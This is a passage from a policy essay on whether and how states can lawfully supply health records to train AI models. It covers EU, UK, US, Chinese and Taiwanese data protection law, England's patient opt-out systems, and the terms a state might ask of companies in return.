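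The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators can ask which attacks it tried on the model, who ran them and when, and whether it used differential privacy. The board adds that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the protections work, the developer may have broken the GDPR's accountability rule even if nothing has leaked.

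The ratio of training data to weights, which the board lists among useful evidence, is a poor guide for a state because having few weights per patient did not protect everyone in the *Nature* audit.

### Hamburg, France and the UK

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a large language model stores no personal data because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relations between them. On this view, people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. This is hard to reconcile with the later experiments in which models copied whole passages of patients' notes.

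The French regulator, the CNIL, follows the board. In its 2025 guidance, it expects developers to attack their own models and document the results, and it applies the GDPR if the risk of someone extracting personal data is more than insignificant. It also accepts that a system built around such a model may fall outside the GDPR if strong safeguards prevent extraction. This is sensible for a hospital that only sends queries to the system, but the organisation hosting the weights would still hold personal data.

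The British regulator, the ICO, has long distinguished between models that contain personal data by design and models that leak it by accident. A nearest-neighbour model belongs in the first group because it stores patients' records. The ICO has since become the Information Commission, which in October 2026 published expectations for developers of generative AI. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds that these expectations broadly match the EU's but differ on documentation and sensitive data. The regulator developed them through its work with the largest AI companies, so a health service could not apply them unchanged to a model of coded events.

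### The same data can be personal for one holder and not another

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wound up Banco Popular. It invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, but had not told the commenters it would do this. Some complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court.

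In EDPS v SRB, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal in that recipient's hands. But the organisation that collected the data has the duty to inform people, and the court judged that duty from the organisation's position at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to tell the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

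Under the ruling, a statistics office that sends out coded histories still has to tell people who will receive them, so it cannot avoid explaining a new use by calling the data anonymous. The developer might fall outside the GDPR, but only if it cannot work out who anyone is, and that condition is hard to meet with life histories like Maria's.

Italy's regulator applied this kind of reasoning to patient data in September 2026, when it fined the Italian arm of IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million. Rock Consultancy's *Italian Regulator Fines IQVIA €7 Million* (2026) concludes that removing names does not take data outside the law if someone can still single out a patient.

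The EDPB has since followed the court's approach in draft guidelines on anonymisation, which it adopted in July 2026 and opened for comment until 30 October. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under this approach, anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out a difficulty with DNA, because keeping a dataset away from a person's relatives does not stop someone else from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person.

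If regulators apply this approach to weights, a model's legal status could change each time someone passes it on. The same weights could be anonymous for a hospital that has no other data on the patients but personal data for a company that bought a leaked copy of the records. Status could also change over time, which is why Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) recommends rechecking anonymised data as re-identification techniques improve. Rechecking is useful only while the state can still withdraw the model.

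### The EU's proposal to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this idea to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if somebody else could. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that this went further than the court had and would greatly narrow the concept of personal data.

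The member states rejected the change. Their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026 and announced in Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* gives the history. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position. It had not done so by late October, and members had tabled more than 1,000 privacy amendments, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the Austrian campaign group noyb. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart. The 2016 definition remains in force until a change is agreed.

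Other parts of the member states' position may matter more to patients. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists a broad definition of scientific research, with exemptions for those who carry it out, and a clause, with safeguards added by the member states, that allows sensitive data to be used to develop and run AI systems. noyb's *AI* (2026) exaggerates in calling the result "digital expropriation", but the clause could let companies justify training on health data without a national law authorising it.

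### What a state needs before it supplies data

A state first needs a legal basis. Companies can often rely on their legitimate interests, which the EDPB's opinion discusses at length, but the GDPR does not let public authorities do so when carrying out their tasks. They usually need a law that gives them the task. Health data need a further justification, such as research or public health, which normally also requires a law with safeguards for patients. The Court of Justice has held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, this further requirement applies to the whole set. A mention of a disability in a school file could therefore bring the entire file under it.

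The state also needs a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the records. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible if there are suitable safeguards. The purpose of a general model is harder to state. The EDPB concedes that developers may not know every use in advance, but expects them to state the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether they plan to sell it. It also says that training and use may be separate activities. Training a model to study heart disease may therefore be compatible research, while using the same model to price insurance would need its own justification.

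That protection lasts only while the weights count as personal data. Once they are anonymous, the GDPR no longer limits what they can be used for, and only a contract or another law can stop the insurer.

The GDPR requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of health data, and it must be done before any processing begins. To be useful for model training, the assessment should cover the weights as well as the records, because the weights are meant to leave the secure environment. It should state who will hold the weights, which attacks staff will try on them, and what result would stop a release.

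If a state gets these steps wrong, the consequences for the model depend largely on whether its weights are anonymous. The board considered three situations.

| Situation after unlawful training | The board's advice to regulators |
|---|---|
| The weights contain personal data and the same organisation uses them | Decide case by case whether the original breach makes the use unlawful |
| The weights contain personal data and another organisation uses them | Ask whether that organisation checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach |
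| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The earlier breach should not affect its use |

The last row is troubling because a health service could train on records it had no right to use, show that the model was anonymous, and keep it. Regulators could still penalise the training, but a fine paid by one public body to another is a weak deterrent.

### Refusing after the model exists

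The GDPR gives people only limited rights to withdraw their data from use by a state. The right to erasure does not apply where a public authority needs the data for a task in the public interest, or where erasure would seriously impair research. People can object to the use of their data in research, unless the research is necessary for a public-interest task. Losing one history out of millions would hardly impair the research, so the state's best argument under the research exception would be the cost of retraining, which is modest for a model like Foresight.

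Exercising a right against a company that holds only the weights would be harder still. The company has no list of names, and the GDPR does not require it to identify people solely to answer their requests. To show that the weights contained her data, Maria might have to give the company the medical history she wanted erased.

A specific right to opt out, like the one in the European Health Data Space, adds to the protection in general data protection law. Taiwan's Constitutional Court reached that conclusion in August 2022. For years officials had supplied researchers with coded records from the national health insurance database, which covers almost everyone. In 2012 a group of residents, supported by the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, asked the insurer to stop passing on their records for purposes other than insurance. The insurer refused, and the administrative courts upheld the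 refusal.

The Constitutional Court accepted that research could go ahead without consent. But it held the law unconstitutional because it had no clear rules on how officials could store, process and share the database, and gave people no way to refuse secondary use. It also found that Taiwan lacked an independent body to supervise data protection. It gave the legislature three years to act. If no law had been passed by then, people could demand an end to secondary use of their records.

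The Taiwanese court treated coded records as still protected by the constitutional right to privacy because someone might be able to trace them to a person. NHS policy, by contrast, exempts anonymised data from the national opt-out. The Taiwanese reasoning is better because people may object to the use itself as much as to the risk of exposure. But the case was about a database, and the judgment does not settle what should happen to a model trained on someone's data before they refused.

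### The United States and China

American law mostly protects records and has few rules about what people make from them. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies collect, use and disclose personal information in a "system of records", meaning files from which an agency retrieves information by name or number. Agencies must publish a notice describing each system, and under a 2002 law they must assess the privacy impact before developing or buying technology that handles identifiable information, as GAO explains. Nobody looks up a person's file in a model's weights by name, so the Privacy Act probably wouldn't cover the weights even if it covered the records used to train the model.

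The act normally requires written consent before an agency discloses a record, but it has many exceptions. One allows any "routine use" that the agency has announced and considers compatible with the original purpose. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a 2026 report from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes abolishing that exception and the one for officials with a "need to know". It also proposes basing the rules on the purpose and risk of each use rather than on the filing system, and creating an investigator within Congress with the power to inspect high-risk processing directly. The report is not a bill but one member's agenda for the Congress that meets in January 2027.

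Trahan also wants courts to recognise harms that cost the victim no money. Stanmore Cooper's lawsuit illustrates why. Cooper, a pilot, hid his HIV infection from the aviation regulator but disclosed it to claim disability benefits. Federal investigators found him by comparing the two agencies' records. He sued over the distress, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the Privacy Act's damages do not cover emotional harm. A patient who sued under the Act over distress after a government model leaked their diagnosis would face the same limit.

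HIPAA, the medical privacy law, does not cover de-identified data. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most geographic detail and all dates except the year, provided it does not know that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is "very small". The first method would remove the date of Maria's heart attack but leave her diagnoses. It is a checklist for records and cannot sensibly be applied to model weights. The expert method could work for a model, if the expert tried attacks on it and looked at individual patients.

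Patients have had little success challenging this system. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (Tian and Ning, 2026) describes a case in which the University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google years of de-identified records to train a model that would predict patients' needs. A patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued, but a federal appeals court threw out the case because he could not show concrete harm.

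China's rules look much stricter because its Personal Information Protection Law classes medical information as sensitive and requires a person's separate consent to its use. Tian and Ning argue that one uniform consent rule doesn't suit medical AI, because many organisations handle the data and their purposes change. They propose varying the form of consent with the risk and letting people revise it later. Even that would be difficult for a national database, and a state would more likely rely on the law's exception for official duties.

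### Can a model pass if a few people are exposed?

Taken literally, the EDPB's phrase "for any data subject" rules out judging a model by its average risk. If membership in the training data revealed that a person had cancer, a few exposed patients like those in the *Nature* audit would be enough for the model to fail the EDPB's test, however safe everyone else was.

It is less clear whether a model trained on a whole population is personal data, because learning that someone's records were in the training data reveals nothing about them. A regulator would need to see attribute inference tests on the most exposed people, and nobody has published such a test on a state's model. Because the developer has to prove that a model is anonymous, a state should treat the weights as personal data unless it can show otherwise.

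Critics could reasonably object that almost no useful model would meet such a standard. Under the Court of Justice's case law, the test is whether the risk is insignificant "in reality", and an attack that requires most of a patient's file, hundreds of reference models and a breach of contract may not be realistic. This objection has some force for a model that stays on a state's servers, but it is weaker once the weights leave, since contracts did not stop UK Biobank's data from being put up for sale. A model that fails the test is not banned, but whoever holds the weights must protect them, justify their use and answer to a regulator. These duties are fair when the model was trained on records that people could not withhold.

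Differential privacy for each patient is the most direct way to meet the standard. Lawmakers could make "insignificant" measurable by setting a legal risk limit of the kind Kazan and Reiter would use to calculate epsilon. For models trained without such a limit, regulators could require results for the most exposed patients rather than accept an average.

Even a model that passed could still predict from other people's records that Maria is likely to develop an expensive illness. Data protection law would then hardly apply to the weights. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by classing systems that price health insurance or decide on public benefits as high-risk, which adds duties for their developers and users but doesn't forbid the use. If a state promises that a model will never set premiums, it needs a law that binds everyone who holds the weights, whether or not the weights are anonymous.

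## Who should decide, and who should benefit?

Even if a state could prove that its model reveals nothing about Maria, the invented patient, she might still object to it. She may not want her illness to help a company make money, or she may distrust the ministry that would use the predictions. Better privacy protection resolves neither objection. Somebody has to decide whether her record goes into the training data and who profits from the model.

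### Four ways to decide

If the state asks for individual consent, Maria decides, and her record stays out unless she agrees. But people who consent tend to differ from those who don't, as UK Biobank's volunteers differ from the rest of the UK population. Consent also works poorly for a general-purpose model, because Maria cannot give informed consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet.

An opt-out system includes everyone's records except those of people who refuse, which keeps the data nearly complete and still gives people a choice. People seem to prefer it once they have weighed the alternatives. NHS England's *The opt out landscape and patient choice* (2025) describes workshops in which 106 people spent 18 hours on the subject and widely agreed that an opt-out was better than asking everyone to opt in. But silence counts as agreement only if people know they can refuse. Understanding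 Patient Data, a British initiative that studies attitudes to health records, polled 1,279 UK adults in May 2026 and found that 36% did not know they could (*About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*).

Parliament can also decide for everyone, as Denmark's did when it let researchers use the registers without consent. By the end of the English workshops, about a quarter of the members saw a strong case for allowing no opt-out. They described a "social contract" in which people who receive free care accept that the service will use their data. This is a serious argument, especially for rare diseases, where one patient's treatment depends on other patients' records. But some people bear more of the risk than the majority that imposes this duty. A woman hiding from a violent partner, for example, has more to lose from a leak than the average voter. Many of the transgender people, sex workers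 and survivors of domestic abuse in the smaller groups thought a right to refuse was essential, however secure the data were.

A law can also give the decision to a minister. According to Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?*, the 2026 Bill gives the health secretary power to compel every part of the NHS, including GPs, to disclose data for a single patient record. Understanding Patient Data's *Single Patient Record Second Reading Briefing* (2026) notes that the Bill creates no new powers for research or commercial access, although the infrastructure could later support AI development. The GP committee of the doctors' union told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it had taken no part in discussions about who would see the record or for what purposes.

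A standing public panel or an independent access committee can review projects individually and ask questions few patients would think of, such as who will hold the weights and which attacks the developers have tried. NHS England's *Principles of data use and access* (2025) draws on workshops with 101 people, sessions with 88 from seldom-heard groups and a survey of 4,000. It reports that participants thought it essential to have lay members from diverse backgrounds alongside the specialists, and that they cared more about consistent rules and visible penalties than about how officials organised the committees.

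The main objection is that committee members cannot consent on anyone's behalf, and whoever appoints them may want the projects to go ahead. A board whose job was to help researchers approved Foresight. Members' views also change as they learn. Most of the 101 finished their three days more confident about data use than they began, so they no longer represented people who had not attended. The campaign group medConfidential calls parts of this programme "little more than push polls" in *Opt out rates over time* (2026). That criticism is hard to reconcile with one of the programme's main recommendations, that people should keep the right to refuse research.

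Governments can combine these methods. A law can forbid some uses, and a committee can review the remaining projects. But neither helps people whose objections are overruled, so an opt-out is still worth having.

### England's two opt-outs

An English patient who wants to keep her records out of research has to refuse twice.

| | Type 1 opt-out | National data opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| How to set it | A form at the GP practice | Online, by phone or in the NHS App |
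| What it stops | The GP record leaving the practice for purposes other than care | Use of confidential patient information for research and planning |
| What it misses | Records held by hospitals and other services | Direct care, anonymised data and disclosures that the law requires |
| Share of patients | About 3.3% (March 2025) | 5.7% (June 2026) |

The second percentage, which Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026) takes from the official dashboard, is slightly above the 3% to 5% that the Health Data Research Service's chief executive gave the Lords that month. The first is less certain. Ministers say in a written answer on Parallel Parliament that nobody records type 1 opt-outs centrally, and medConfidential derives its total of 2.0 million from figures that NHS England collects from practices.

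When the national opt-out applies, staff remove the person's whole record before releasing the data. But Understanding Patient Data notes that ministers have granted a growing number of exceptions. Neither opt-out covers tax, benefit or school records, and people rarely know that officials link these to health data. Only 28% of the 2,068 people surveyed for NHS England's *Cohort 4 national engagement on data* had heard of this.

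Many people also wrongly believe they have opted out. In the May 2026 poll, 27% said they had, while the official rate in England was 5.62%. Polls are unreliable here, since women reported fewer opt-outs than men and the official counts show the reverse. Even so, a developer who trained on every record without a registered opt-out would probably include millions of people who believe they have one.

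The government is reviewing the system. In the 2025 workshops, 77% of members would accept losing the right to refuse planning uses, provided they could still refuse research. Removing that right would be risky for model training, because a model that forecasts hospital admissions is both a planning tool and a research project. A developer who called it planning could include everyone's data. Workshop members remarked that planning and research are hard to separate.

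### What has made people refuse

The first wave of refusals came in response to care.data, a plan to copy GP records from across England into a national database for research and planning. NHS England paused it in February 2014, after doctors and campaigners complained that patients had not been properly told, and closed it in July 2016. The first official counts, from 2016, were 1,461,877 type 1 opt-outs and 1,228,832 of the kind that later became the national opt-out. By July 2018, two years after the scheme closed, the second figure had risen to 1,602,910.

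In May 2021 the government tried again with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a collection of coded GP records. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) used official figures in *NHS national data opt-outs* to show that 1,339,862 people set a national opt-out between the end of May and the end of June, which raised the rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. Among people in their forties, the rate more than doubled, to 6.04%. The government postponed the collection twice and has never started it.

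Many of those people may have chosen the less useful opt-out. Type 1 opt-outs, which would have kept their records inside the practice, rose by only about a quarter. medConfidential blames NHS England for directing people only to the national opt-out.

The 2026 rise in opt-outs was much smaller. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter of 21 August from James Frith, the minister for health innovation, who put the rise at about 60,000 people in four months, or roughly 0.1% of the population. The headline goes further than the letter, in which Frith attributed the rise to media interest. He wrote separately that he was worried about mistrust of Palantir, the company behind the Federated Data Platform, and its effect on people's willingness to share data. He also said that the 2021 surge had started from below 1%, but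 the official figure was 2.77%.

Palantir is still a plausible cause. Opt-outs jumped in May and June, when newspapers were covering the company's access to patient data, but also cyberattacks and digital identity cards. Of the people in the May poll who remembered stories about Palantir, 41% said the coverage had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it had not.

Patients who use the national opt-out to protest against Palantir withdraw their records from cancer research but leave them on Palantir's platform. The opt-out does not apply there because NHS England classes the platform's current work as direct care. In September, 44,000 people instead filed objections under data protection law, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Palantir* (DAUK, 2026), a protest by a doctors' association, reports that the government has since decided to keep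 the company's contract until March 2029.

### How refusals skew the data

Suppose 20,000 of a million records, or 2%, belong to one minority group. If 5% of people opt out overall but 15% of the group does, 950,000 records remain, 17,000 of them from the group, and its share falls to about 1.8%.

A developer who knows the group's true size can correct for the missing records by giving each remaining record more weight. The correction fails if the people who refuse differ from the rest of their group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 have HIV, and that 400 of them are among the 3,000 who opt out. The remaining data contain 600 cases in 17,000 people, a rate of 3.5% instead of the true 5%. A model trained on these records will underestimate the group's risk by about 30%, and the developer can't detect the error from the remaining data.

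Opt-outs can also create false associations in the data. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of anxiety and an unrelated rare cancer. If both conditions affect who opts out, the remaining records can make one look like a cause of the other. Random opt-outs do less damage. In their example of a study of 10 million adults, the chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 falls from 80% to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do.

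Nobody knows how much opt-outs distort the data. In June 2021 the opt-out rate was 11.35% in Oldham and 2.31% in Doncaster, with no clear relation to deprivation. medConfidential argues that opt-outs have had no material effect, because researchers would have publicised any harm to the pandemic dataset. This argument is weak because researchers cannot see the records that would prove the harm. The claim that opt-outs ruin research is weak for the same reason. NHS England could narrow the dispute by publishing opt-out rates by ethnicity and broad diagnosis, as it already does by age, sex and area.

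Losing 5% of records hardly matters for most models. In the Dutch contest to predict births, adding records beyond about 100,000 people improved predictions little. The loss matters more for rare diseases and small groups, and some people in those groups have good reasons to refuse. Overriding their refusals would make the data look more complete, but it could also lead patients to tell their doctors less. In 2021, 1.3 million people opted out in one month over a plan that still allowed refusals, and a plan that allowed none could damage trust further.

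More people would probably stay in if they could refuse only some uses of their data. The national opt-out is all or nothing, so a patient who objects only to companies using their data has to withdraw it from university and NHS research too. People in all three strands of the 2025 study wanted to be able to choose which uses to refuse.

### What people think of companies using the data

Companies are the users people trust least. In the May 2026 poll, 47% supported the NHS working with research organisations, 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. The same share, 35%, supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools. In a July 2026 YouGov survey of 2,097 adults for the campaign group Eko, 76% thought it unacceptable for American technology firms to handle patients' data for the NHS, according to Understanding Patient Data. That question was about handling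 records for the service, not training models on them.

The May poll is less useful for judging how people react to bad news. Of those who remembered stories about UK Biobank, 43% said the coverage had made them more supportive of using patient data. News that volunteers' records were on sale seems unlikely to have had this effect. Some respondents may have been thinking of the charity's medical discoveries or restating their general view.

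People are more favourable when asked about the terms of access. Of 2,000 people surveyed for NHS England's *Value Sharing Framework for NHS data partnerships* (2023), about 70% thought it appropriate for the NHS to recover its costs, and 70% thought it should share in revenue from products that used its data. But in the later survey of 4,000 people, about one in three said it was wrong for the NHS to make money by charging for access. Workshop members, who had more time to consider the question, broadly wanted the NHS to make a surplus if it kept the money, and did not regard this as selling their data. The condition people attach to commercial use has hardly changed in a decade. Ipsos' *Commercial access to health data*, a mid-2010s report that drew on interviews with 2,017 people, found that most accepted commercial use if it had a clear public benefit and proper safeguards.

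### What a state can ask for in return

Keep Our NHS Public (2024), a campaign group, lists the returns that an NHS advisory centre has considered, including royalties, shares and cheaper products. Each has a weakness when the product is a trained model.

| Term | What the public gets | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access fee | The cost of supplying the data, perhaps with a surplus | It has little to do with what the model is worth |
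| Licence with royalties | A share of sales | Nobody can easily say how much of the value came from the data |
| Free or discounted use by the public service | Benefits for the people whose records trained the model | Hospitals still pay to install and check it, and the discount may end |
| Equity stake | A share in the company's growth | The state profits from approving more uses, and the shares may become worthless |
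| Limits on where or to whom the company may sell the model | Some protection against uses the public rejects | The state can hardly enforce them once the weights have left |

Fees are the simplest option, and they are low. NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS) charges* sets £1,431 for a new application from April 2026, £1,290 for each release of data and £445 per dataset per period. A company that received two datasets covering five yearly periods would pay about £7,200, before any charge for linking them. That may be a fair price for staff time, but it would be very low for data used to train a commercial model. In secure environments the NHS prices each project separately, and NHS England's *Commercial pricing approach* includes a "value share" in the total but does not give its size.

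The 2023 framework says that the price should depend on how the user will use the data, so a university and a company with the same project should pay the same. This is sensible because universities also start companies. The framework also recommends clauses that let the NHS negotiate a share if a non-commercial project later becomes a product. These clauses are important for models because a research model can become a commercial one without further access to the records.

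Equity has already disappointed several English hospital trusts, which took shares in Sensyne Health, a company that analysed their patients' de-identified records. The shares lost nearly all their value before the company left the stock market in 2022. Free use is safer and comes closest to what workshop members wanted, because they thought benefits such as early access to treatments should be a high priority. They also wanted organisations to show that the benefits would reach England or the UK, and did not think it was enough for the research to happen there.

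### Should public records end up in private models?

Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* compares public spending on AI with earlier subsidies for oil, coal and tobacco, and warns that public services could become private black boxes. The essay is mostly about government contracts for AI tools, but its argument is stronger for health records, because patients could not withhold them and the company would keep the model's weights after its data licence ended. The NHS might then pay for predictions from a model trained on its own patients' records, without being able to inspect how the model made them.

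Since 2019 the UK government's principles have ruled out exclusive deals over NHS data. These principles offer little protection when the data is used to train models, because even if ten companies have equal access to the records, each has exclusive control of the model it trains.

The case for company access is that health services rarely turn findings into products, which requires paying for trials, winning a regulator's approval and maintaining the software for years. The ABPI, which represents drug companies, says the industry provides £1 in every £6 of commercial research spending in the UK and can take its research elsewhere. It complains that some data holders exclude companies or insist on an academic partner. It also proposes giving part of the fees to the hospitals and GP practices that prepare the data, which now bear the cost without a fair return. That would be fair whoever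 the customer was. Its request to delay publishing what companies are studying is harder to accept, because patients cannot object to a project they have not heard of.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a company can access the records without owning the weights. ABPI says that developing AI algorithms requires direct access to patient-level data, but it also says that methods that keep the data hidden are valuable for training models. A state could let a company train a model inside the secure environment, keep the weights there, and sell the company the right to run the model for its customers.

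Companies would invest less on those terms, because a rival might get the same right. A compromise modeled on patents could give the company exclusive commercial rights for a fixed number of years, while the health service used the model free and the state kept a copy for auditors to test. Hospitals would then still have the model if the company failed or raised its price.
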